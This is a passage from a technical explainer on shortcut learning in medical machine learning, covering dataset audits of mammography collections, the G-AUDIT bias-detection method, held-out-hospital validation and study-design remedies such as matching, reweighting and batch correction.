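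In a public copy from the data-sharing site Kaggle, the average AUC over 20 splits was 0.979. The small difference arose because one patient had all four of the suspicious images that were 1,282 pixels wide. Whenever she was in the test set, the training data had no images of that width. It was only two pixels narrower than a common width among normal images, so the model treated her images as normal. Looking up each image's exact size in a table would still have separated the groups perfectly.

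Most developers resize images before training, which makes their dimensions identical. The team tried this and two other remedies.

| Remedy | What the model then received | AUC, team's copy | AUC, public copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dimensions | 1.0000 | 0.979 |
| Resize to 224 × 224 | Texture | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Equalize the shorter side, then resize | Texture | 0.930 | 0.853 |
| Keep only images under 0.5 megapixels | Dimensions and texture | 1.0000 | 0.980 |

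Resizing fails because the images start at different sizes. Shrinking an image from 2,816 pixels wide to 224 reduces its width by a factor of more than 12, while shrinking one from 467 pixels reduces it by a factor of about two. The two groups therefore lose different amounts of detail, and they may also have different compression marks from earlier processing. The team offers a similar explanation but did not test it. Keeping only small images also failed, because even the small normal images (0.48 megapixels) were larger than the typical suspicious ones (0.27 megapixels).

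### A sub-collection and a record number that predicted cancer

Every CMMD image measures 2294 × 1914 pixels, so the geometry check could only return 0.5. The texture check returned 0.6275, so the team looked at how the dataset was put together. CMMD has two parts, D1 and D2, which its creators describe openly.

| Sub-collection | Benign breasts | Malignant breasts |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 544 | 563 |
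| D2 | 12 | 753 |

The two characters at the start of each patient identifier show which part the patient belongs to. The rule "D2 means malignant" detects 753 of 1,316 malignant breasts, a sensitivity of 0.572, and wrongly flags 12 of 556 benign ones, a false positive rate of 0.022. By the formula for a yes/no input, the AUC is

(1 + 0.572 − 0.022) / 2 = 0.775

which agrees with the team's figure of 0.7753.

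The team discarded D2 and kept D1, which is almost evenly balanced. D1 passed the geometry check at 0.5000 and the texture check at 0.5810, and the team adopted it as the corrected dataset. They later found that the serial number in the patient identifier predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.9926.

This is because the list contains long runs of patients with the same diagnosis. When the team divided the serial numbers into ten equal groups, the malignant shares, from the lowest-numbered group to the highest, were 54%, 36%, 89%, 43%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 88%, 100% and 98%. Based on these rounded shares, a rule that treats higher numbers as riskier would have an AUC of only about 0.64. Decision trees did far better because they could learn each run separately.

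An image model doesn't see the serial number, so this result does not prove that models trained on D1 images are biased. They would be if the images also changed along the list, perhaps because the hospital replaced its equipment. Toufah's team did not test for a link between the images and their position in the list, but Perlich's team found one in the KDD Cup data. Record order can also cause trouble when the images don't change along the list. For example, a developer who kept the last fifth of D1 as a test set would have almost no benign cases in it.

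### Results that depended on later decisions

The other datasets gave less dramatic results, and the team ran fewer checks on them.

| Dataset | Geometry | Texture | Sub-collection | Record number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAU-BCMD, public copy | 0.979 | 0.847 | not run | not run |
| CMMD, both parts | 0.500 | 0.628 | 0.775 | not run |
| CMMD, D1 only | 0.500 | 0.581 | not applicable | 0.993 |
| CBIS-DDSM, both cohorts | 0.654 | not run | not run | 0.540 |
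| INbreast | 0.486 | not run | not run | not run |
| VinDr-Mammo, 60% of images | 0.573 | not run | not run | not run |
| M-SYNTH (simulated) | not run | 0.507 | not applicable | not run |

(M-SYNTH's texture figure comes from a different set of 15 image features. It also had a check on breast density and radiation dose, which returned 0.50 because of how its creators had built the dataset.)

The verdict is least secure for CBIS-DDSM, a collection of scanned film mammograms. Its geometry AUC was above 0.60 in every repeated split, but on the dataset's official training and test split it was 0.588 for patients with masses and 0.563 for those with calcifications. It exceeded the 0.60 threshold only when the two groups were combined, at 0.618. The team decided to judge by the average over repeated splits after seeing these results. The geometry of scanned film may also contain some real information,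 because image size could reflect breast size if the films were cropped to the breast.

That choice affects how far the findings generalize. The team had planned to withdraw its general claim if all five additional datasets passed. It tested only three of them, and CBIS-DDSM fails only if you accept the average over repeated splits or count the combined cohorts.

The team also added the batch and record-number checks after finding the problems those checks detect, and ran the first KAU-BCMD check before writing any protocol. The protocol was an internal document and was not in a public registry. All three authors work for a company that develops mammography software, and two of them have applied for a patent on checking model inputs.

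These problems cast little doubt on the largest results. Both copies of KAU-BCMD and the combined CMMD fail at every threshold from 0.55 to 0.75, and anyone can recalculate the 0.775 from four counts. The borderline results deserve less confidence. The D1 test set had 168 malignant and 163 benign breasts, so chance alone would typically shift an uninformative model's AUC by about 0.03. A texture score of 0.581 is therefore hard to distinguish from 0.60, and D1 would have failed at a threshold of 0.55.

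The audit did not measure how much the leaks would raise a diagnostic model's score. That would require training the model with and without the leaking information.

### Utility and detectability

A metadata-only baseline cannot show whether a field has left a trace in the measurements. Some fields predict the diagnosis but can't be detected in the images, as may be true of the D1 serial number, while others are easy to detect but unrelated to the diagnosis. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method that measures both how strongly a field is linked to the diagnosis and how easily it can be detected in the data. According to ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026), researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed the method, and *npj Digital Medicine* published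 the work in 2026.

Utility is how much an attribute reveals about the label. G-AUDIT calculates it as mutual information:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

A is the attribute and Y is the label. H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures its uncertainty. For a yes/no label, the entropy is 1 bit when both answers are equally common and 0 when every case has the same label. H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known.

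In the worked example, half of the 1,000 samples were cancers, so the uncertainty about the diagnosis, H(Y), is 1 bit. Among surgical specimens, 82% were cancers, which leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty. Among needle biopsies, 11% were cancers, which leaves 0.50 bits. The weighted average is 0.60 bits, so the collection field has a utility of 0.40 bits, or 40% of the original uncertainty.

Detectability is how well the attribute can be recovered from the data that the diagnostic model will see. The auditor trains a separate model to predict the attribute from the images, text or measurements, and then calculates

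MI(A; Â) = H(A) − H(A | Â)

where Â is the predicted attribute. G-AUDIT adjusts its measures for the number of categories and for agreement by chance.

The main difficulty is that a model may guess the attribute by recognizing the disease. Suppose most cancers in a dataset come from hospital A. A model that recognizes cancer can then guess the hospital fairly well, even if the hospital left no trace in the image. An earlier version of the method, for images only, dealt with this by measuring detectability among patients with the same label. The formula, from Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, is

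CMI(Â; A | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

The 2023 team tested the conditional measure with an "invisible artifact". They marked some skin images as having an artifact without changing any pixels, and marked malignant images more often than benign ones. Models predicted the imaginary artifact well above chance, but the conditional measure was close to zero, which correctly showed that the artifact was not visible in the images.

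The measure also detected 32 of the 36 combinations of artifact and strength of association with cancer that the team tried. The four it missed all involved very light image compression, which had practically no effect on the cancer models. It also detected random noise too faint for people to see.

### How the audit runs

G-AUDIT first calculates each attribute's utility from the labels and metadata, without training a model. It then measures detectability by cross-validation, predicting every record's attribute with a model that was not trained on that record. Plotting utility against detectability shows which attributes are high on both.

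If the disease affects the data, as cancer affects a skin image, the auditor trains a separate attribute model for each label, which serves the same purpose as the 2023 formula. If the data instead describe causes of the outcome, as with measurements that precede a death, the auditor trains one model on everyone, because separating the labels would create false links. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of two causes of death, injury and disease. Among people who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a disease, even if the two are unrelated in the population.

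The scores are not easy to compare across datasets, so the team added an optional calibration that expresses utility as a possible fall in AUC:

1. Add an artificial marker that a model cannot miss, such as a watermark, an extra word or an extra column. At first, the marker matches the label in every record.
2. Flip the marker in some randomly chosen records to weaken the link. If it matches the label in 80% of a balanced dataset, for example, its utility is 0.28.
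3. Train a diagnostic model on these data and test it on records with the same link between marker and label.
4. Test it again on records where the marker always points to the wrong label, and calculate how far the AUC falls.

Repeating this at different strengths gives a curve that shows the auditor the worst-case drop in performance for a real attribute with the same utility. The calibration is deliberately pessimistic, because real attributes are rarely so easy to detect and few clinics would completely reverse the link between attribute and diagnosis. A new clinic is more likely to use one scanner for everyone, which makes the shortcut useless but not misleading. But the calibration considers one attribute at a time, so it may underestimate the drop for a model that uses several.

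### Skin images and clinical notes

The team applied G-AUDIT to the task of separating malignant from benign lesions in ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images. They left out images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
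| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and age have similar utility. As a rough guide, a balanced yes/no field with a utility of 0.052 would give the right label about 63% of the time, compared with 61% for a utility of 0.035. They differ much more in detectability. A network could identify the year from the image quite reliably but could hardly estimate the patient's age. Year is therefore the more likely shortcut. It is also harder to justify as a medical signal, whereas melanoma risk does change with age.

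The year and the image dimensions are probably proxies for the clinic and its camera. They were detectable even though the team had cropped and resized every image to the same dimensions, as with KAU-BCMD. The calibration gave a worst-case fall in AUC of about 0.2 for these three attributes. Skin colour was moderately detectable but had no link to malignancy in this dataset, so it could not be a shortcut to the label. A model could still work less well on some skin colours.

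ICT&Health describes how such links arise in a skin dataset from two clinics. One clinic mainly treated people at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general practice. They used different cameras, and one regularly placed rulers in its photographs. The 2023 method ranked data source as the greatest concern in HAM10000, another skin dataset from two sites, ahead of skin colour, rulers and ink markings.

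For text, Drenkow and colleagues used 5,201 extracts from medical records that contained potentially stigmatizing words. The word "claims", for example, can express doubt about a patient or refer to insurance. The three tasks were to judge whether the writer doubted the patient's credibility, described the patient as not following advice, or described the patient's appearance or behaviour in a loaded way. The audit covered the patient's race and sex and the note's clinical specialty.

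In the advice and appearance tasks, specialty had higher utility than race or sex. A model is therefore more likely to learn that certain departments use certain language than to identify race or sex directly. Specialty can still lead to unequal results, because every obstetrics patient in the data was female and about 95% of patients in the children's department were Black. In the credibility task, all three attributes had low utility, although sex was more detectable than any other attribute in the three tasks.

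### Missing values in intensive care

The third test used 34,386 intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, a public database, to predict which patients would die. The inputs covered the first 24 hours of each stay. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing-value indicators, which record whether a measurement is absent. Some treatments, such as ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure, were also highly detectable. In the calibration, the worst-case fall in AUC was as much as 0.2 for some attributes.

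Missing temperatures were especially easy to detect because the table used a negative number as a placeholder. Deleting the "temperature missing" column would not hide them, since a model could learn that the negative number marks a missing value. Filling the gaps with the average temperature may not solve the problem either. If hundreds of patients have exactly the same value to several decimal places, a decision tree can treat that value as another placeholder.

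As with test orders, whether a model should use missing values depends largely on how stable recording habits are. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections from central lines, warns that missing-value indicators assume those habits stay the same. If a hospital starts requiring nurses to tick a box for every routine check, a tick may no longer reveal anything about the patient.

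The intensive-care test also compared six types of model for measuring how detectable each attribute was. Their rankings of the attributes broadly matched how easily each one could be recovered from inside a trained mortality model, with rank correlations from 0.75 to 0.92. The results varied enough that the team recommended using several models.

*ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for checking the embeddings of medical images, also combines methods. In simulated data with no shortcut, three of its 12 methods raised false alarms, but requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated them. That rule also lowers sensitivity. Only five methods detected a weak shortcut, so the toolkit would not have given it the highest rating.

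### Feature importance and column removal

When a model receives metadata as ordinary columns, developers can also test how much the trained model relies on them. Permutation importance, a common approach, shuffles a column's values among the test patients and measures how far the AUC falls. Column removal deletes the column, retrains the model and compares the scores. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* applies a broader version of column removal to models that predict which proteins interact. Its framework changes the training data or the model to remove a suspected source of bias, then checks how performance changes.

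Both approaches can mislead when columns overlap. Suppose the table in the worked example also has a "department" column, which is "surgery" for every surgical specimen and "radiology" for every needle biopsy, so the two columns contain the same information. A model that uses these two columns but not the protein has an AUC of 0.85.

| Test | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|
| Delete one column and retrain | 0.85 |
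| Delete both columns and retrain | 0.50 |
| Shuffle one column, if the model weights both equally | 0.76 |
| Shuffle both columns together | 0.50 |

Deleting only "department" or only "collection type" makes each column look unimportant, even though the model depends completely on the two together. Shuffling one column makes it look much less important than it would without the other. If the model used only "department", shuffling "collection type" would have no effect.

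Clinical measurements can overlap with metadata in the same way, as prolactin did with the collection setting in Thorpe's data. A developer who removed the setting might see no change in the AUC and conclude that the model had never used it.

It is safer to remove related columns as a group and then test whether the remaining inputs can still predict the removed columns. If they can, the model can still use the shortcut. Even a correct importance score shows only how much a model uses a column, not whether that use is legitimate. A shortcut will also improve performance on test patients from the same source as the training patients, so a harmful column can look helpful.

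### Variables that nobody recorded

All of these checks need the variable to have been recorded. *OpenBrain* (2026), a release of 35,838 brain scans with computer-generated labels, includes an audit of how label quality varies with metadata. Race and health status were recorded too rarely for the team to compare error rates between groups. Age and health status were also missing more often from scans flagged for possible quality problems than from the others. Leaving out incomplete records, as the G-AUDIT team did with the skin images, could therefore remove some of the cases that most need checking.

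Some researchers are trying to find problem groups without metadata. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) tests one such method, CAPRA, on images of eyes, skin and chests. The team trained the diagnostic models without metadata but used it to calibrate CAPRA and to check the groups. CAPRA may reduce how much metadata a developer needs, but this test does not show that it works without any.

A recorded field can sometimes substitute for a missing one. In Liefaard's platelet study, the hospital's name partly substituted for the missing processing times, but it could not have revealed a change in handling over time within a single hospital.

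## Testing on held-out hospitals and batches

A developer can look for shortcuts that nobody recorded by knowing only which hospital or batch each sample came from. In a held-out-site test, the developer trains the model on some hospitals or batches and evaluates it on others. A pattern that exists only at the training hospitals doesn't help the model at the others. Howard's team did this by keeping all of a hospital's pathology slides in the same fold.

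### Why random splits hide a shortcut

Suppose three hospitals each contribute 30 blood samples to a cancer study, and a developer uses three-fold cross-validation. The table shows where the samples go if the developer assigns them at random (with perfectly even folds, for simplicity) and if each hospital forms its own fold.

| Hospital | Samples | In each random test fold | In the folds by hospital |
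|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 cancer, 3 control | 9 cancer, 1 control | All 30 in fold 1 |
| B | 3 cancer, 27 control | 1 cancer, 9 control | All 30 in fold 2 |
| C | 15 cancer, 15 control | 5 cancer, 5 control | All 30 in fold 3 |

Now suppose the model detects nothing about cancer but can identify each hospital from how it stores blood. With random folds, the training data always include 20 samples from every hospital. The model learns that 90% of hospital A's samples are cancers, 10% of hospital B's and 50% of hospital C's, and it scores each sample by its hospital's share. Each test fold has 15 cancers and 15 controls, which form 225 cancer-control pairs. The model ranks 171 pairs correctly and 11 wrongly, and the other 43 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 0.86.

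When the folds are split by hospital, the model is tested on a hospital that was not in its training data. It gives all 30 samples the same score, so the AUC is 0.50. If the model also used the weak protein from the worked example, its AUC would be about 0.64, because the protein is equally predictive at a new hospital.

Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) demonstrated the problem with simulated gene-activity data in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*. They divided samples into two groups with no real difference between them and added a batch effect. When both batches contained the same mix of the two groups, cross-validation gave roughly the right error rate, about 50%. When each batch contained only one group, cross-validation estimated an error rate of zero, but the models were still wrong about half the time on independent data.

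With real data, the overestimate is usually smaller. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) used 103,438 recordings of the heart's electrical activity from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They trained models on four sources, tested them on the fifth, and compared the result with the estimate from cross-validation on the four training sources. Cross-validation with random folds overestimated the AUC by 0.04 to 0.11 on average, depending on the type of model. When the folds were split by source, the estimate was within 0.03 of the test result on average, but the error for a single source could be much larger. A separate network identified a recording's source with 97% accuracy, compared with 42% for always guessing the largest source.

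If the real signal is weak, site differences can account for almost all of a model's apparent success. Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2025), in *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth*, tried to recognize depression from brain scans of 7,012 people at 31 sites. Their two models had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 58% and 55% when every fold contained people from all sites. On sites absent from training, balanced accuracy fell to 51% and 53%, compared with 50% for chance.

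Leinonen and colleagues recommend random folds when several hospitals develop a model together for their own use. But sample handling can change over time even within the same hospital, and the platelet test that Liefaard and colleagues developed failed on new samples from one of its original hospitals.

*Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* (2024) advises developers to test on new batches instead of merging batches and then splitting them. *A scalable deep-learning framework for cancer detection using cell-free DNA* (2026) combined data from several studies and put 70% of each study's samples in the training set and 30% in the test set. It describes this as a way to reduce differences between the two sets. The split does reduce them, but because both sets contain samples from the same studies, the test cannot show how the model would perform on samples from a new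 laboratory.

### Folds for age, batch, date and institution

Developers can also design folds to test for a particular suspected shortcut. Wan, Weinberg and colleagues (2019) did this in *Machine learning enables detection of early-stage colorectal cancer by whole-genome sequencing*, for a blood test that the company Freenome was developing. They had plasma from 546 people with colorectal cancer and 271 without, supplied by institutions and commercial biobanks in the United States, Germany and Scotland. Their classifier used the number of cell-free DNA fragments from each gene.

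The team compared ordinary random folds with four alternatives:

- For age, each fold covered a different age range.
- For batch, all samples from a processing batch went into the same fold.
- For processing date, the folds followed the order in which the laboratory had processed the samples.
- For institution, the team kept batches together and also discarded samples to balance the institutions. They did not hold out whole institutions.

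They first trained models on each suspected confounder alone, as in a metadata-only baseline, and then evaluated the DNA classifier with the same folds.

| Suspected confounder | AUC of confounder alone, ordinary folds | AUC of confounder alone, matching folds | AUC of DNA classifier, matching folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Processing batch | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Processing date | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
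| Institution | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

In ordinary cross-validation, the DNA-based blood test for cancer had an AUC of 0.92, while predictions from the institution's name alone had an AUC of 0.87. Controlling for institution lowered the test's AUC to 0.83 and its sensitivity at 85% specificity from 85% to 71%.

The team concluded that at least part of that fall came from having less training data. Balancing the institutions left an average of 264 training samples per fold instead of 654, and sensitivity also fell when they reduced the training set without changing the type of fold. The fall of 0.09 in AUC is therefore probably an overestimate of how much the classifier relied on institution.

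The chance-level results for age and batch alone were almost guaranteed, because the cancer rates in some batches give no information about the rate in a new one. These results show that the team built the folds correctly. The DNA classifier's AUC barely changed, which is better evidence that it did not depend heavily on batch.

Each set of folds controlled only for the confounders it was designed for, and Wan and colleagues note that an independent test set is still necessary. They found that the classifier performed better than chance on samples with very little tumour DNA. They suggest it may have detected the body's response to cancer, such as changes in immune cells, but a remaining shortcut could produce the same result.

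### Allowing for a smaller training set

Comparing a random split with a held-out test is fairer when both use the same amount of data. Stackpole, Zeng and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Cost-effective methylome sequencing of cell-free DNA for accurately detecting and locating cancer*. Their classifier was based on methylation, a chemical modification of DNA that differs between tissues and changes in cancer. They used plasma from 217 people with colon, liver, lung or stomach cancer and 191 people without cancer. With random splits of the full dataset, the AUC was 0.974.

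The laboratory had prepared and sequenced the samples in 19 batches. The team held out three batches at a time and repeated this 15 times, so that every batch was in the test set at least once. Some samples had data from two batches. When one of these was in the test set, the team excluded all samples in the overlapping batches from training. On average, 331 of the 408 samples remained in the training set.

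The AUC on held-out batches was 0.943, down 0.031 from the original result. The team then made random splits with the same numbers of training and test samples, matched for age and cancer type, and the AUC was 0.954. Holding out batches therefore accounted for only 0.011 of the drop. The confidence interval for the held-out result ran from 0.82 to 1.00, so a larger batch effect is still possible.

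The team also trained the classifier on samples from hospitals at the University of California, Los Angeles, and tested it on samples from a commercial supplier. The AUC was 0.992, compared with 0.982 for matched random splits. When the training and test sources were swapped, the AUC was 0.954, compared with 0.951 for matched random splits. These tests had only 170 samples, but the results do not suggest that the classifier relied heavily on where the blood came from.

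### Processing the same person's blood in different ways

In held-out-site tests, both the patients and the sample handling differ between sites. A stronger experiment is to collect or process blood from the same person in two ways, much as Hou and Huang compared scans of the same tissue from different machines. Any consistent difference in the model's scores must then come from the handling.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable cancer detection from ultra-low-pass WGS via deep contextual modeling*, included such comparisons in an August 2026 study of a cancer test from the company Geneseeq. The test needs only very sparse sequencing of cell-free DNA. The team fixed its cut-off in advance at the score that gave 98% specificity in the training data, then varied four aspects of handling. (Adaptors are short pieces of DNA that laboratories attach to fragments so that a machine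 can read them.)

| What varied | Samples | Same people compared? | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection tube (EDTA or Streck) | 150 unpaired and 50 paired, all without cancer | Yes, in the paired samples | Higher in Streck tubes, but never above the cut-off |
| Sequencing platform | 370 unpaired and 66 paired; all paired samples from cancer patients | Yes, in the paired samples | No significant difference in the paired samples |
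| Time frozen | 742, including 385 with cancer | No | Varied among cancer samples but not significantly among the others |
| Library adaptor | 174, including 88 with cancer | No | No significant difference |

The model classified every sample without cancer as negative. It detected 80.2% of the cancers in the platform comparison, 80.8% in the freezing comparison and 90.9% in the adaptor comparison. Its scores were consistent when two operators processed four portions of blood from the same tube in two sequencing batches.

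The tube result shows why scores matter as well as classifications. Streck tubes, which contain a preservative that stabilizes blood cells, made healthy people's samples look slightly more like cancer. If a study collected patients' blood in Streck tubes and controls' blood in EDTA tubes, this shift would raise the AUC. The team did not test the tubes on cancer patients. It recommends using one type of tube throughout.

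The freezing result is harder to interpret because each group contained different people. The team did not match the groups for cancer stage or the amount of tumour DNA, so the scores may have differed because of the disease rather than the storage.

The absence of false positives is also less reassuring than it seems. One part of the experiment covered 707 people with various conditions other than cancer. In the team's main test on other hospitals, about 3% of people without cancer tested positive, and at that rate there would be about 21 false positives among the 707. Finding none suggests that these samples were easier to classify than usual, so a small shift in score was less likely to push them over the cut-off.

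The test's AUC was 0.930 for 5,996 people from hospitals that had supplied no training data, and 0.929 for 538 people in a public dataset from a different population and another manufacturer's sequencing machines. However, the false positive rate in the public dataset was 8% instead of 3%. A test may therefore need a new cut-off in a new laboratory even if its AUC stays the same.

Together, these results are good evidence that some models can withstand substantial changes in collection and processing. They do not show that the methods are interchangeable. Xu and colleagues say that showing this would require a larger experiment with balanced groups.

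### Shortcuts that carry over to new hospitals

A model can pass a held-out-site test and still depend on a shortcut if sample collection is linked to diagnosis in the same way at the new hospital. For example, if every hospital took patients' blood on the day of surgery and volunteers' blood at a clinic, the prolactin effect that Thorpe's team found would make the hormone seem to predict ovarian cancer at all of them.

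DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The images of COVID-19 patients came mostly from scientific publications and websites, and the images of other patients came from one US hospital. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain, partly because they had relied on the markers that show the left or right side of the body, which looked different in the two sources. Swapping the markers between images changed the predictions.

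Other shortcuts were shared across datasets. In both datasets, people with COVID-19 were positioned differently in the image from people without it. Networks could also recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in new data as well as in the original data. Some of the performance that remained in the Spanish data may therefore have come from shortcuts too, and DeGrave and colleagues warn that external testing alone may not reveal them.

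Hospitals that follow the same procedures are especially likely to share a shortcut. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* (2026) tested models for respiratory infections at seven hospitals in Sichuan, China. The average AUC was 0.770 in the internal evaluation and 0.684 on held-out hospitals. All seven hospitals used the same surveillance protocol and laboratory workflow, so any shortcut created by these procedures would have been available at every hospital. The researchers therefore call the test "quasi-external" and limit their conclusions.

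### Other reasons for a fall in performance

A fall in performance at a new hospital doesn't prove that a model relied on a shortcut. The hospital's patients may have milder disease, or its doctors may define the disease differently. In the heart recordings that Leinonen and colleagues used, patients' average age ranged from 50 to 63 across sources, and one source used a different system of diagnostic codes. Either difference could have affected performance on a new source.

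Researchers can test some of these explanations. The COVID-19 labels for the Spanish X-rays came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients may have had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues repeated the evaluation, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, which made a shortcut a more likely explanation.

Another check is to train and test a separate model only on the new hospital's data. If that model also does badly with a similar amount of data, the task may be harder there. If it does well, the hospital's data probably contain the information needed for a diagnosis, although the local model may have learned a shortcut of its own.

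### Sites with only cases or only controls

AUC cannot be calculated for a site that supplied only cases or only controls, because there are no case-control pairs to rank. *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN With Hierarchical Feature Fusion of rs-fMRI and sMRI Derivatives* (2026) tested a model for recognizing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from brain scans collected at seven sites, two of which had scanned only people without ADHD. The researchers used accuracy, which can still be calculated for such sites, but at those two it measured only how often the model correctly recognized people without the disorder. At the other five sites, the average accuracy was 76.5% when each site was held out, compared with 74.8% for random folds across all the data. Accuracy did not fall when sites were held out, which is some evidence against a site shortcut.

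Zhang, Cidan and colleagues (2026), in *CRC-TrustBench*, had the same problem when they tested models that detect colorectal cancer from gut microbes. They combined 1,953 samples from 15 studies in ten countries. Their best model had an AUC of 0.874 on a random split, and averaged 0.827 on held-out studies and 0.821 on held-out countries. The random split was somewhat lucky, since the average over 30 such splits was 0.857. The average for held-out studies covers only 13 of the 15, because the other two included only healthy people (74) or only people with cancer (11).

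Both of those studies came from India, so when the team held out whole countries, the two studies formed a single test set. The team could then calculate an AUC, but all the cancers came from one study and all the healthy people from the other. Differences in how the two studies handled their samples could therefore have raised or lowered that AUC. Grouping small sites together can make it possible to calculate an AUC without separating the effects of disease from those of site.

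Another problem is that pooling the predictions from all the held-out sites to calculate a single AUC can make the AUC too low. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, illustrate this with the extreme case of one person per fold. If half of 100 patients have cancer, leaving out a cancer patient makes the training set 49.5% cancers, while leaving out a control makes it 50.5%. A model that has found no useful pattern tends to predict the share of cancers in its training data, so it gives cancer patients slightly lower scores than controls. In simulations with random data, where the AUC should have been 0.50, logistic regression averaged 0.23.

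The shift can be much larger when the developer leaves out whole hospitals. In the three-hospital example, the training set is 30% cancers without hospital A, 70% without B, and 50% without C. A model that predicts only these shares gives its lowest scores to hospital A, which has the most cancers. Its AUC is 0.50 within each hospital but 0.14 if the developer pools all 90 predictions. The developer can avoid this error by calculating each hospital's AUC separately and averaging the results. For hospitals with only cases or only controls, the developer can report sensitivity or specificity instead.

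## Removing the shortcut by study design and statistical correction

Developers can counter a shortcut when they plan a study, choose the training samples, process the measurements or train the model. Earlier remedies are usually more reliable, because later ones depend on the samples the study collected.

### Recruiting people and processing their samples

The most effective remedy is to recruit patients and controls at the same sites and take their samples in the same way. For example, a study can enrol all patients whom doctors refer with a symptom of possible cancer and take blood before anyone knows the diagnosis. Those who turn out not to have cancer then serve as controls. This design would have avoided the misleading prolactin levels in Thorpe's ovarian cancer study, because every woman would have given blood at a clinic visit.

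The main drawback of enrolling referred patients is that the study must be larger. If 5% of them have cancer, the study must enrol 2,000 people to include 100 with cancer. A study that recruits cancer patients and volunteers separately needs only 200 people for 100 of each. The model will probably also look less accurate, because many of the controls will have other illnesses, but those are the people a doctor has to tell apart from cancer patients.

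A laboratory can still spoil a well-recruited study by processing the patients' samples one week and the controls' the next. *Propensity scores as a novel method to guide sample allocation* cites a survey of nine public datasets in which up to 99.5% of measured features were correlated with some technical variable. *Best practice for wildlife gut microbiome research* advises researchers to put roughly equal proportions of each group in every batch and to randomize the samples across plates.

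Randomization alone can leave small batches uneven. Suppose a laboratory has 48 cancers, 48 controls and four plates that hold 24 samples each. If it assigns the samples purely at random, about one plate in four will have a split at least as uneven as 15 to 9. The laboratory would do better to put 12 cancers and 12 controls on every plate and then shuffle their positions. The same applies to every later step that handles samples in groups, since *Establishing an analytic pipeline for genome-wide DNA methylation* notes that a batch effect can arise at several points in processing.

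The people handling the samples should not know which ones came from patients with cancer, or they might process those samples sooner or repeat their failed runs more often. The codes on the tubes should be random, because sequential codes could predict the diagnosis, as the patient numbers did in the KDD Cup. Blinding takes little effort, but it cannot correct differences that arose before the samples reached the laboratory.

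### Restriction, matching and reweighting

If the samples already exist, a developer can choose or weight them so that the collection variable no longer predicts the label. The 1,000 samples in the worked example included 450 cancers and 100 controls from surgery, and 50 cancers and 400 controls from needle biopsy.

Restriction means keeping only one type of sample. Keeping only the needle biopsies removes the shortcut but discards 450 of the 500 cancers. Matching means keeping equal numbers of cancers and controls within each collection type. Here that gives 100 of each from surgery and 50 of each from needle biopsies, 300 samples in total. In the matched set, the rule "surgical means cancer" has an AUC of 0.50.

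Reweighting keeps every sample but makes some count more than others during training. The weight for each group is

weight = (number expected if collection and label were unrelated) / (actual number)

Half of the 1,000 samples are cancers and 550 are surgical, so the expected number of surgical cancers is 0.5 × 550 = 275.

| Group | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, surgical | 450 | 275 | 0.61 |
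| Control, surgical | 100 | 275 | 2.75 |
| Cancer, needle biopsy | 50 | 225 | 4.50 |
| Control, needle biopsy | 400 | 225 | 0.56 |

After weighting, cancer cases make up half of each collection type, so neither the collection field nor any trace that collection left in the measurements helps with diagnosis. A well-fitted model then relies on the protein, and its AUC on the weighted data is 0.64 instead of 0.89. Unless the developer also weights the test data, a model that uses the shortcut will still appear better.

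Weighting reduces the precision of the model's estimates. Each needle-biopsy cancer counts 4.5 times, so a few unusual or mislabelled ones can noticeably change the model. The effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 485, by a standard formula that divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights.

All three remedies work only for recorded variables, and matching and reweighting also need both cancers and controls in each category. The Boston hospital in the platelet study supplied 94 cancers and no controls, so neither method can balance its data. Matching can remove real information if the matched variable is a sign of the disease, such as weight loss in cancer. Balancing can also lower the combined AUC while improving the model, as it did with Tsue's mammograms.

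### When batch correction can separate disease from batch

Batch correction changes the measurements instead of the selection of samples. The simplest model behind it is

measurement = a + b(label) + c(batch) + noise

where the label is 1 for cancer and 0 for a control, and the batch is 1 for batch A and 0 for batch B. The effect of the disease is b and the effect of the batch is c. The aim is to subtract c and leave b.

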